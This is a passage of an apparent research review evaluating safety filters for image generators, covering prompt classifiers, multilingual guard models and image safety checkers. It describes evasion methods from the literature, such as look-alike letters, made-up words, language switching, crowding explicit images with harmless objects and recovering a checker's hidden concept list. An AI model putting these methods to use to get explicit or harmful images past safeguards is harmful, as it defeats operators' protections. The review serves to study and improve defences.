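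The developers give the same explanation that Yang and colleagues gave for GuardT2I, that a prompt loses its forbidden meaning as it becomes more likely to pass. But even when the search aimed only to get past the filter, no more than 7.34% of the prompts passed, which casts doubt on the test. That task is easy, since a harmless prompt such as "a kite on a beach" would pass almost every time. The search probably stalled, so its failure at the harder task of passing the filter while keeping the forbidden meaning is weak evidence that SafeGuider is robust. The test also leaves out attackers who rephrase their requests in fluent English.

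SafeGuider transferred fairly well to other generators. It missed 5.37% of the sexual I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% with FLUX.1, a newer model that uses two text encoders. One of these encoders, T5, isn't a CLIP model, and the developers had to retrain SafeGuider's network for it.

### DiffGuard, a text classifier without attack prompts

An ordinary text classifier works from the words of the prompt, without using the generator's encoder. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three general language models to classify prompts. The smallest, DistilBERT, has 67 million parameters and took about 40 minutes to train.

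The dataset contained about 250,000 texts, 60% of them safe. The safe texts were mainly image captions and prompts for DALL·E. The unsafe ones included explicit web captions, descriptions of scenes from a film site's parental guides, and titles of gore videos. Both groups also included Wikipedia comments, about a third of which were abusive. The dataset contained no attack prompts, and most of the unsafe texts were not written as prompts.

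DiffGuard still caught most attack prompts in two tests. But its false positive rate depended heavily on whether the developers first cleaned the test prompts by lowercasing them and removing numbers, punctuation and web addresses. Each pair of rows below shows the same trained model with and without this cleaning.

| Model | Test prompts | SneakyPrompt, missed | MMA-Diffusion, missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
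|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | As written | 2.1% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Small | Cleaned | 7.0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Medium | As written | 2.1% | 10% | 52.2% |
| Medium | Cleaned | 20.1% | 1% | 0% |

Removing capital letters and commas doesn't make a harmless prompt safer, but the model had probably learned to associate certain formats with unsafe texts because its safe and unsafe examples came from different sources. It was then more likely to classify the harmless test prompts as unsafe, because another language model had written them as full, punctuated sentences. SafeGuider's training data has the same weakness, but its harmless test prompts were captions like the ones it had trained on, so the tests would not have revealed a similar error.

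Cleaning eliminated the medium model's false positives but raised its misses on SneakyPrompt from 2.1% to 20.1%, so it worked partly like a higher threshold. The tradeoff was much better for the small model. On MMA-Diffusion, cleaning reduced both false positives and misses for both models.

El Khader and colleagues also tested an existing language model, which they did not train, that judges whether one statement follows from another. To check whether "a dog on a beach" breaks a rule against dogs, the operator asks the model whether it follows that the text is about a dog. On the SneakyPrompt test, this model had an accuracy of 96% to 97%, depending on the threshold. The best fine-tuned version reached 96%, and the small one reached 95% with cleaned prompts. Training on 250,000 examples therefore produced a smaller filter but no visible gain in accuracy over a somewhat larger model that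 had never been trained for this task.

This test may have been easy. The only unsafe example the paper prints from it is openly worded, which suggests that the set contains the requests SneakyPrompt tries to disguise, perhaps instead of the disguised versions. El Khader and colleagues didn't report how the untrained model did on MMA-Diffusion, where the difference could be larger.

The claim that DiffGuard beats the best earlier filters by more than 14% comes from another test, of 1,433 prompts. The medium model missed 6.1% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 4.5% of the harmless ones. But the four filters it was compared with were all image checkers, and their results were taken from an earlier paper. Judging images is a different task from judging prompts, so the 14% doesn't show that DiffGuard is better than any other prompt filter.

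### Twenty thousand attacks among a million pairs

Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, trained a filter on a million prompt-picture pairs, half of them safe. The unsafe half included 20,000 pairs altered with MMA-Diffusion, which can disguise both the prompt and the picture. The filter examines the prompt and the picture together, so it can act only after generation, but its results show that testing a filter on an attack it was trained on can be misleading.

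| Attack | In training data? | Success against three older checkers | Success against the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Yes | 54.20% to 75.10% | 2.22% |
| I2P | No | 3.30% to 8.24% | 2.34% |
| Query-free, gradient search | No | 0.46% to 0.78% | 0.31% |
| Query-free, genetic search | No | 0.57% to 1.26% | 0.15% |
| Query-free, greedy search | No | 0.67% to 1.15% | 1.13% |

The new filter's large improvement is on the one attack that supplied its training data. The older checkers already stopped more than 90% of attempts from the other attacks, leaving little room to improve. Against the greedy search, the new filter did worse than two of the three older checkers. The other attacks were too weak to show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar ones.

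Some of Muneer and Woo's figures are also hard to believe. Against their filter, the greedy search succeeded 1.13% of the time with one prompt but only 0.21% with four, even though more attempts should not make an attacker less successful.

Muneer and Woo don't give a false positive rate, but their accuracy of 92.31%, precision of 85.24% (the share of flagged items that were really unsafe) and detection rate of 92.89% together imply that the filter blocked about 8% of the safe items. They also acknowledge that their safe examples need to match the unsafe contexts better, meaning that the million pairs lack safe examples that are hard to tell from unsafe ones. They didn't train a version without the 20,000 altered pairs, so they couldn't measure the effect of the attack data.

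### Comparing a prompt with its labelled neighbours

Retraining takes at least a few minutes and some care, but an operator can update the filter in *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) by adding an example to a list. The list holds embeddings of prompts with labels such as "benign", "violence" or "sexual content". For a new prompt, the filter finds the 11 closest unsafe examples and the 11 closest safe ones, and a small trained network turns the two sets of similarities into a safety score.

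Using several neighbours helps with hard benign examples. The nearest unsafe neighbour of "a hot dog stand on a beach" might be "a dog on a beach", but the other unsafe examples would be further away, and some safe prompts about food would be close matches. If the filter flags a prompt, the system still generates the picture, then blurs the parts that match the unsafe examples. The developers argue that this deprives an attacker of the clear "blocked" or "allowed" result that many automatic searches depend on. However, an attacker can still see what the filter left unblurred.

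The filter removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the detected nudity on four sets of prompts. It did less well by a stricter measure, because at the chosen threshold Stable Diffusion's own safety checker still flagged the final image as unsafe for 14% to 20% of the prompts.

To measure what the training contributed, the developers removed the trained layer that reshapes the embeddings and compared prompts by their original CLIP embeddings. Nudity removal on a SneakyPrompt set fell from 92.8% to 83.2%. This suggests that the encoder's own embeddings account for most of the removal and that training on labelled prompts adds about ten points.

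This experiment is unreliable. The full system scores 92.8% here but 99.5% in the main results, apparently on the same set. A version that blocked flagged prompts outright removed only 74.5% of the nudity, when it should have removed nearly all of it, since the filter flagged about 99% of the SneakyPrompt prompts.

*Disciplined Diffusion* does not report the size of its training set or a false positive rate. For harmless requests, it reports an average score for how well pictures match their captions, which falls only slightly, from 24.56 to 24.45. The average can stay that high even if the filter needlessly blurs a small share of the pictures.

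### What an outside benchmark adds

T2I-RiskyPrompt (Zhang et al., AAAI 2026) doesn't promote its own prompt filter. It didn't test SafeGuider or DiffGuard, but the NSFW text classifier that did very well on it also appears in SafeGuider's comparison.

T2I-RiskyPrompt contains no harmless prompts, but in SafeGuider's test the classifier blocked 29% to 35% of ordinary captions. At least part of its success on T2I-RiskyPrompt must therefore come from blocking prompts too readily. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested an NSFW text classifier on disguised sexual prompts, and it was about 60% accurate. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have had to block 89% of the harmless prompts. The paper's proposed detector, which works inside the generator, would have blocked 7.15%.

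T2I-RiskyPrompt is also easier for text filters than real traffic would be. Zhang and colleagues had language models polish the prompts so that each one clearly expressed its unsafe subject. The prompts have a perplexity of 86, compared with 1,891 to 3,143 for five earlier collections. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a low value means fluent, predictable wording. They conclude that unsafe prompts are easier to recognise than unsafe pictures. That may hold for polished prompts, but users and attackers write less clearly.

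Even so, the benchmark does show gaps between subjects. With the text classifier in place, 58.8% of the prompts for copyrighted cartoon characters still succeeded, compared with 1.3% for explicit pornography. SafeGuider's attack data covers seven kinds of offensive or illegal content but not copyrighted characters, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on them.

### Attack data, encoder or threshold

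The choice of threshold explains much of the gap between SafeGuider and its competitors. OpenAI's tool was set to block very little and GuardT2I to block far too much, so both look worse than they would at SafeGuider's false positive rate or at a better-chosen rate of their own. The threshold doesn't explain why SafeGuider has low error rates on both attacks and captions.

The results on MMA-Diffusion help to separate the other two explanations:

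| Filter | Attack prompts in training? | Works from | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | Yes, including this attack | Generator's embedding | 1.12% | 0.15% to 0.70% |
| DiffGuard, small, cleaned prompts | No | Text | 0% | About 2% |

DiffGuard caught every attack without training on attack prompts or having access to the generator's encoder, so neither is necessary for detecting these prompts. This may be because the examples printed in both papers still contain recognisable pieces of explicit words. The two tests used different harmless prompts, so their false positive rates don't show which filter is better.

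For filters that do work from the encoder, the best evidence is still *AEIOU*, where leaving out the attack prompts made hardly any difference. The paper attributes this to ordinary and disguised unsafe prompts having similar meanings inside the encoder, even though they look different to a person. If so, a filter that learns to recognise openly worded requests there can also recognise many disguised ones without training on them. SafeGuider had no version trained without attack prompts, so it is unknown how much of its performance depends on them.

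Attack data is most likely to matter for fluent prompts like ART's, which contain no strange strings and which text detectors have already let through. SafeGuider missed 1% to 2% of these prompts, while every competitor missed at least 26%. However, the difference in style between attacks and captions could inflate the result most for these prompts, and their labels come from image classifiers that make errors.

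SafeGuider's advantage most likely comes from training on labelled image prompts of any kind, which the encoder makes possible with a very small network. The contribution of attack prompts in particular is unproven. Measuring it would require training four filters on the same ordinary examples, two that work from the text and two that work from the embedding, and adding attack prompts to the training data of one filter in each pair. The developer would then set all four to the same false positive rate on harmless prompts from real users of image generators, and compare them on fluent attacks that none of them had trained on.

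## Prompts in other languages, disguised spelling and nonsense words

The main tests of Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider used English prompts. But people also prompt image generators in many other languages, mix two languages in one sentence and misspell words, and attackers do the same on purpose. Such prompts are hard to filter because a filter and a generator can split and represent the same text differently. One may then lose a concept that the other keeps, as Li, Wang and Wang document in *Mind the Gap* (2026).

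### When the generator understands more than the filter

Older generators often produced nonsense when given a request in Chinese, because their text encoders had learned mostly from English captions. This accidentally protected them from unsafe prompts in Chinese. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 long unsafe prompts in English and then in Chinese, making ten pictures per prompt with all external filters switched off. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 28% of the pictures from the English prompts were unsafe, but none from the Chinese prompts were, because those pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request.

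Newer multimodal generators, which combine a language model and an image generator in one system, could interpret the Chinese prompts. Between 18% and 24% of the pictures from three of them were unsafe. Leng and colleagues describe these rates as high, but for one of the three, Janus Pro, the rate was about two-thirds lower than the 61% it had reached in English.

An operator who keeps an English prompt filter when moving from the first kind of generator to the second therefore opens a gap. Commercial services have had such gaps too. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Villa and colleagues that used response times to work out how DALL·E's filters were arranged and found languages that the filters covered poorly.

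### Detection rates by language

Few tests compare image prompts across languages. Kim and colleagues ran one on OpenAI's moderation service. They used a language model to translate their English prompts into German and Arabic, and then into one regional variety of each.

| Prompts in | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 30.01% | 0.21% |
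| Standard German | 31.86% | 0.42% |
| Bavarian | 24.14% | 0.25% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 27.71% | 0.21% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 25.23% | 0.25% |

Switching from English to standard German or Arabic made little difference. Regional varieties mattered more, and in Bavarian the service missed about a quarter of the prompts it had caught in German. The largest problem, though, is that the service missed 70% of the unsafe prompts even in English. No native speakers checked the translations, so real Bavarian prompts could give different results.

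The service is a lenient filter and hardly ever blocked harmless prompts in any language. A stricter one, an open NSFW text classifier, blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It blocked only 8.0% in Jamaican English, so unfamiliar wording doesn't always raise the error rate. Kim and colleagues left this classifier and Latent Guard out of the German and Arabic tests because both handle only English.

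Several multilingual guards for chatbots could also serve as prompt filters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares them on RTP-LX, a set of toxic text prompts in many languages. The scores are F1, which combines precision P and the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both are high. These are some of the results:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 other languages |
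|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 80.6% | 17.3% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 92.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 74.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| ShieldGemma (text version) | 76.1% | 73.4% | 59.8% | 66.7% | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% | 40.7% | 42.7% |

WildGuard performs very well in English but very poorly in Arabic, where its F1 is 17.3%. If it raised no false alarms, that score would mean it caught only 9.5% of the toxic Arabic prompts. *MrGuard* (2025) gives a similar example of a guard that catches an unsafe prompt in English but misses its Chinese equivalent.

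Llama Guard 4 has a different problem, because it scores low even in English. It scored higher in Arabic, though *PL-Guard* (2025) doesn't include Arabic among the eight languages it lists for the Llama Guard series. Guards follow different policies, and Llama Guard's may not count much of this toxic language as a violation.

Qwen3Guard labels prompts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Strict mode blocks controversial prompts and loose mode allows them. Changing from strict to loose lowered its score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, which suggests that the guard labels many more toxic prompts "controversial" in Arabic than in English. An operator who chooses a setting based on English results could therefore get much weaker protection in Arabic.

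These figures are at best a rough guide for image generation. The evaluations of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard use text written for chatbots, and neither guard appears to have been tested on image prompts in several languages, nor does Llama Guard 4. F1 also doesn't show how many harmless prompts a guard blocks in each language.

### Does training carry over to other languages?

WildGuard was trained on an English dataset. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) translated that dataset into 16 other languages and added about 430,000 natural conversations with chatbots. In the table, the resulting guard scores slightly lower than WildGuard in English and 68 points higher in Arabic. The two guards started from different language models, so the translations may not explain the whole difference, but English training alone clearly did not carry over to Arabic.

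Training on many languages seems to carry over much better to new languages. PolyGuard's 17 languages don't include Indonesian, yet it scored 74.6% in Indonesian, almost the same as Qwen3Guard, which was trained on Indonesian. Both guards did worse in Indonesian than in the other languages listed separately in the table, so the Indonesian test is probably harder.

*CultureGuard* (2025) also reports good results in languages it had not trained on, after converting an English safety dataset into eight other languages. *CREST* (2025) deliberately relies on this effect. It groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on one or two widely used languages from each group, 13 in all.

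But on another test, XSafety, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 72.1% in English to 35.3% in other languages. A developer who relies on transfer between languages should at least test the filter in each language the generator understands, including those without training data.

### Letters that look alike

A word list compares characters, so it can miss "dog" if the "o" comes from the Cyrillic alphabet. The two letters look the same to a person reading the prompt but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number.

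Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that one such letter can also change the picture. They swapped a single letter in an unimportant word of a request for a photo of an actress, and DALL·E 2 drew women with features, clothes and jewellery associated with the culture that uses the letter. The main cause was the text encoder, which had learned to associate letters from different scripts with different cultures. This association was statistically significant for all five groups of characters they tested, but for none of them in an encoder trained on about a hundred languages.

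This experiment measured stereotypes and changed words that the picture didn't depend on, so it doesn't show how often a generator still draws a dog when the word "dog" is altered. The altered word might disrupt the generator as much as the filter.

Ordinary spelling mistakes had a small average effect in Kim and colleagues' tests. They added random typos to English prompts until the embeddings had shifted as much as they would in a dialect. Detection rates fell by 0.7 to 6.6 percentage points for the text classifier, 1.4 to 3.6 for Latent Guard, and at most 2.8 for OpenAI's service. An attacker, however, would misspell the words that affect the filter's decision, which random typos mostly miss. In one of the paper's examples, typos in a few descriptive words cut the classifier's score for a bloody scene from 0.77 to 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5.

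Typos also roughly doubled the rate of false alarms. Latent Guard blocked 3.8% of the harmless prompts when they were spelled correctly and between 6.3% and 8.9% when they contained typos.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked DALL·E 2 for pictures containing text, such as two farmers talking with subtitles. The text came out as gibberish, but when they used some of it as a new prompt, they got pictures of birds. They concluded that DALL·E 2 seemed to have its own vocabulary and warned that such words could get past filters.

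Their own evidence was mixed. One string produced pictures of bugs and pests only about half the time, and they had trouble finding other reliable strings. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst quoted in Analytics India Magazine, thought random chance was the best explanation. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* raises further objections. People had picked the published pictures from a larger set, few outsiders could check the claim, and the invented words didn't always combine sensibly, as the words of a language should. DALL·E 2 also had to draw something for every prompt, even a meaningless one.

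The most convincing explanation is that the string for birds shares its first tokens with the Latin names of two bird families. Millière (2022) makes this argument in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* and considers the phrase "hidden vocabulary" misleading.

Millière's own experiments are more worrying for prompt filtering than the original claim. They used made-up words that contained fragments of real words from several languages, or that resembled a certain kind of word, such as the name of a medicine. These words produced images of the intended subject fairly consistently, so a person could choose a subject and make up a word for it rather than find a working string by chance.

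Some of the words worked on both DALL·E 2 and the smaller DALL·E mini, but others didn't. One word produced butterflies on DALL·E 2 and mushrooms on DALL·E mini. The paper shows sample pictures but doesn't measure success rates, so it is hard to tell how common such failures are. Nonsense words are therefore another case where a label may be correct only for the generator that made the picture.

### Five remedies

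This table is a judgement based on how each remedy works and on the evidence that exists:

| Remedy | Other languages | Look-alike letters | Nonsense words | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the prompt first | Can help | Little use | Little use | Translation errors and delay |
| Normalising characters | No use | Helps | No use | Can damage names and text in other scripts |
| Flagging improbable text | No use | May help | Helps | Blocks rare names and mixed languages |
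| Reading the generator's embedding | Largely untested | Should help | Helps | A new filter for each encoder |
| Adding such prompts to the training data | Helps | Probably only for the letters included | May help with similar strings | Labelled examples, including harmless ones |

**Translation.** *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on translating image prompts. The team worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where 524 people submitted about 26,000 pictures they considered harmful, along with the prompts. Many prompts mixed English with a local language, and the team tested these on two text guards, once as written and once with the local language translated into English.

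| Verdict on mixed-language prompts | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe only as written | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe only after translation | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Unsafe both times | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Safe both times | 92.97% | 74.10% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the second row, the prompts flagged only in English. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma considered unsafe in English, 39% had passed in mixed form. But the first row, the prompts flagged only in mixed form, is nearly as large, so translation mostly changed which prompts the guards flagged. The total flagged rose only from 4.90% to 5.46% for ShieldGemma and from 20.63% to 20.93% for Perspective API.

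Some of those changes were improvements. One guard rejected a request for a man holding a rope when the word for "rope" was in a local language, but accepted it in English. Other changes may be noise, since rewording a prompt within English could also flip some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues didn't test this, and they had no separate labels to show which verdicts were right.

An operator could check both versions and block a prompt if either is flagged. ShieldGemma would then flag 7.03% of these prompts and Perspective API 25.90%. This closes the gap that worries Rastogi and colleagues, but it also keeps the false alarms from both versions. Every prompt also needs a translation and a second check.

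Even a perfect translation doesn't give a filter knowledge of a culture. Some participants in Nigeria considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because they associate cats with witchcraft, and a filter couldn't learn that from any English wording. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested culture-specific prompts on five generators that shared a prompt filter. The filter was weak overall, passing 92.1% of control prompts, but it was even weaker on the culture-specific prompts, passing 98.9%.

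A service can normalise characters by replacing look-alike letters with their Latin counterparts before the filter reads the prompt. This takes little computation and works well for letters on the replacement list. The crudest version rejects every letter outside the Latin alphabet, which would exclude most of the world's scripts. Struppek and colleagues point out that people could no longer name places and things that have no Latin spelling. A gentler rule, which they didn't test, would convert a letter only when the rest of the word is in Latin script.

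They also tried fixing the encoder itself. Starting from a copy of the original, they trained it to reduce this loss:

loss = −mean cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ mean cos(E(z), E′(zₕ))

E is the original encoder, E′ is the copy, z is an ordinary prompt, and zₕ is a prompt with one letter replaced by the look-alike h. The first term keeps the copy's embeddings of normal prompts unchanged. The second term pulls the embedding of an altered prompt toward that of the normal one. After 500 training steps, the effect of five look-alike letters had almost vanished, and a standard measure of picture quality had worsened only slightly, from 17.05 to 17.22 (lower is better).

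The reported measurements cover only the five letters the encoder was trained on, so they do not show whether the fix extends to others. The fix could also backfire if the prompt filter still receives the raw text, because the generator would now correctly interpret the altered "dog" while a word list would still miss it. An operator who repairs the encoder should also normalise the filter's input.

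A filter can use a language model to detect nonsense words, because they make a prompt very unpredictable. GuardT2I does something similar when it compares a prompt with its translation, and its false alarm over the name of an Indian language suggests that this method would also flag harmless prompts. About a fifth of the prompts in *Going PLACES* switch language within a sentence, and an English model would probably rate many of those as improbable too. The method also misses fluent euphemisms. A low probability is therefore a better reason to send a prompt to a slower, better guard than to refuse it.

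Filtering on the generator's own embedding is the best-supported remedy for nonsense prompts, since SafeGuider missed very few of the held-out ones. In principle it should also suit other languages, because the filter only has to handle a language as well as the generator does. But a network trained on English embeddings may not separate harmless from unsafe Chinese prompts, especially with a newer encoder that handles Chinese well. Latent Guard's sensitivity to English dialects suggests that sharing the encoder doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

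### How much foreign-language data a filter needs

Kim and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that a small share of dialect prompts in the training data can bring a filter's rate of wrongly blocked prompts in dialects close to its rate in standard English. They trained a text classifier on the same number of prompts each time and varied the share written in five English dialects. With no dialect prompts, the two rates differed by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap was 5.2 points with 0.5% dialect prompts and 0.1 points with 1%.

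The results at 0% and 0.5% varied widely between training runs, and the task was unusually easy. The unsafe prompts came from one collection and the harmless ones from another. The best versions were almost 100% accurate, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. The test used the same five dialects as the training data. Real prompts in an unfamiliar language would probably need more than 1%.

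Machine translation is the cheapest source of examples. Kumar and colleagues asked people to judge samples in 16 languages, and the majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the verdict on the English original, with agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Individual judges agreed with each other much less, at 0.46, so the labels were a bigger source of error than the translations. Translated text still doesn't read like natural writing, and Kumar and colleagues found that adding natural conversations made their guard more reliable on mixed-language text.

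There is less reason to expect training on one disguise to help with another, because SafeGuider's measurements showed that the encoder places obfuscated prompts far from nonsense-token prompts. Kim and colleagues also found that typos and dialects affected filters differently, even when both moved the embeddings equally far. A developer should therefore hold out a whole type of disguise for testing.

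A developer who translates attack prompts into Hausa should also translate their safe counterparts. Otherwise the filter may treat Hausa itself as unsafe, just as it might treat any mention of the groups named in ART's prompts. The developer can check for this by testing the filter on harmless prompts from Hausa speakers.

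## What tests of image safety checkers reveal

A look-alike letter, a made-up word or a sentence in Bavarian can get a request past a prompt filter. These disguises don't directly affect an image safety checker, because it never receives the prompt. If "a dog on a beach" and a euphemism for it produce the same image, the checker gives that image the same score in both cases.

Image checkers make different errors from prompt filters. They can miss a subject that their developers left out, a small detail in a crowded scene, or a painting of something they learned to recognise only in photographs. They also can't use the prompt to settle doubtful cases. A picture of a politician in handcuffs could be a film poster or faked news, and the prompt would often show which. The prompt's wording still matters indirectly, because a different prompt can produce a different scene, which the checker may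 classify differently.

### How the checkers decide

Stable Diffusion's original checker, from 2022, resembles Latent Guard but works on pictures. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because CLIP's developers trained it to match pictures with captions, a picture of a dog should have an embedding fairly close to that of the word "dog". The checker compares the picture x with 17 stored concepts:

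Block x if cos(E(x), cᵢ) > tᵢ for any concept i.

E is the image encoder, cᵢ is the stored embedding of a concept, and tᵢ is its threshold. The thresholds are only 0.18 to 0.22 because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a short text a high similarity. Three more concepts stand for children. If the picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, so it blocks more readily.

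Suppose the list contains "dog" with a threshold of 0.19. A close-up of a dog might score 0.26, and the checker would block it. A photo of a harbour with a dog on one of the boats might score 0.15 and pass. The operator can add a concept or move a threshold, but CLIP is the only part of the checker that can be retrained.

Q16 and NudeNet learned from labelled pictures instead. Q16 also uses CLIP, but it compares each picture with only two text embeddings, one for acceptable content and one for unacceptable. Its developers started with ordinary sentences calling an image positive or negative, then adjusted the two embeddings to fit 2,941 photographs that people had rated as morally good or bad. NudeNet detects only nudity and doesn't use CLIP. Its developers trained a network from scratch on about 160,000 pictures labelled by software.

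The newest kind of checker is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and written instructions and outputs text. The operator writes the policy into the instructions and can ban a new subject by editing them, as with a word list. These models are slower and cost more per picture than older checkers, and their output depends on how the operator phrases the instructions.

### What the first checker left out

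Stable Diffusion's developers published the checker's code and its 17 embeddings, but not the words they were computed from. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) ran CLIP over long word lists and looked for identical embeddings. One pass took about a minute. They identified 15 of the 17 words exactly and made close guesses at the other two.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the checker didn't screen for violence, gore or faked pictures of real people. The extra caution about children only lowered the thresholds for these sexual concepts, so it didn't help with violence either.

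Sexual pictures could pass the safety checker if they contained enough other things. CLIP produces one embedding for the whole picture, so every harmless object in it pulls the embedding away from the forbidden concept. Rando and colleagues report that pictures from one prompt that added such objects got through about half the time.

The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the same scene showed Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump near one of the banned concepts. Nobody could have predicted this from the list of words, so it makes sense to test a checker on harmless pictures of many different people.

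The study suggested checking each part of a picture separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. It also argued that removing unsafe pictures from the generator's training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Friedrich and colleagues' later experiments with cleaned training data make that doubtful.

These findings are out of date for commercial services. They still matter for interpreting research, because many teams, including Yang and colleagues, kept using the same checker to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

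### Ten thousand pictures in eleven categories

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared eight checkers on the same pictures. They gathered the pictures by searching for 158 unsafe keywords in two collections, one from the web and one of AI-made pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each picture, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed on. After dropping unclear pictures, they had 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones, about half of them AI-made.

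The 11 categories come from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E and range from sexual content and violence to political content, health misinformation and spam. The safe pictures came from the same keyword searches as the unsafe ones, so many of them are probably easy to mistake for unsafe ones. This makes the test harder than ordinary traffic.

The labels are uncertain. The researchers' agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. When a checker disagrees with a label, its result may therefore still match the judgment of an annotator who was outvoted.

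GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now several generations old, did best overall with an F1 of 70.9%. Two smaller open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, reached 55.9% and 54.9%. The older classifiers cover too few categories for an overall score, but Q16 and NudeNet together reached 66.5% on the categories they cover. Researchers often use this pair to label pictures, as Mehrabi and colleagues did in FLIRT.

The checkers' performance varied widely by subject. Averaged over the checkers that cover each category, F1 was 77% for shocking content and 76% for sexual content, but only 50% for self-harm, 43% for harassment and 35% for hate. Hateful pictures often depend on a symbol that takes some knowledge to recognise. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful pictures that both Q16 and GPT-4V classified as safe, including some with neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

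F1 also doesn't show how GPT-4V and Q16 differ in the kinds of errors they make. On the hate category, GPT-4V caught 85.6% of the unsafe pictures but blocked 42.5% of the safe ones, while Q16 caught 69.4% and blocked 16.6%. Q16 had the higher F1 (53.3% against 42.3%), but an operator who worried much more about hateful pictures than about blocking safe ones could reasonably prefer GPT-4V.

Qu and colleagues prompted each vision-language model in three ways and took the majority verdict. The first prompt asked whether the picture was safe. The second added the definition of the category, and the third also told the model to ignore its own idea of "unsafe". Writing out the policy raised GPT-4V's F1 from 61% with the first prompt to 68% with the second and 71% with the third, without any training.

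Checking 1,000 pictures cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes. At that price, checking the 4 billion images people make each week with OpenAI's products would cost $80 million. Newer models are likely to be much cheaper for the same quality, and OpenAI already uses a monitoring model on finished images. Small classifiers are still attractive as a first check, with a larger model used only for doubtful pictures.

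### Photographs and AI-made pictures

Most of the older checkers' developers trained them on photographs, but in an image generator they have to judge AI-made pictures. The sexual category gives the clearest comparison, because seven of the eight checkers cover it:

| Checker | Labelled pictures its developers trained it on | F1, real pictures | F1, AI-made pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | None | 83.3% | 72.7% |
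| NSFW_Detector | Real | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| NudeNet | Real | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| MultiHeaded | AI-made | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 86.6% | 82.7% |

The two classifiers trained on real pictures lost 5 to 11 points on AI-made ones. MultiHeaded gained 12 points, although its developers had trained it on only 800 pictures. This fits Qu and colleagues' explanation that a checker does best on the kind of picture it learned from.

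That explanation doesn't account for LLaVA's 19-point gain in the table, which came without any special training on AI-made pictures. The two halves also contain different pictures, and F1 tends to rise when a larger share of the pictures is unsafe. Across all categories, 44% of the AI-made pictures were unsafe, compared with 36% of the real ones. If the sexual category follows the same pattern, the difference would have raised scores on AI-made pictures, so it can't explain why most checkers did worse on them.

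AI-made pictures are harder than real ones only for some checkers and some subjects. From real to AI-made pictures, Q16's F1 fell from 69.3% to 61.2% on violence and from 76.2% to 38.4% on deception, but rose from 63.0% to 83.6% on shocking content. GPT-4V's overall score was nearly the same on real and AI-made pictures, at 71.2% and 70.7%. The plain average of its 11 category scores fell further, from 69% to 61%, because it did badly on some AI-made categories, such as hate and spam.

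Qu and colleagues looked through the mistakes and noticed two features common in AI-made pictures. One was an artistic style, as in paintings of nudes or fights. The other was a grid of four or nine small pictures in one frame.

To test the effects of artistic style and grid layout directly, researchers started with real unsafe pictures that Q16, NudeNet or NSFW_Detector had classified correctly. They made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings and versions in larger and larger grids. After they removed any series in which the content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The checkers generally classified fewer images correctly as the style got stronger or the grid got larger.

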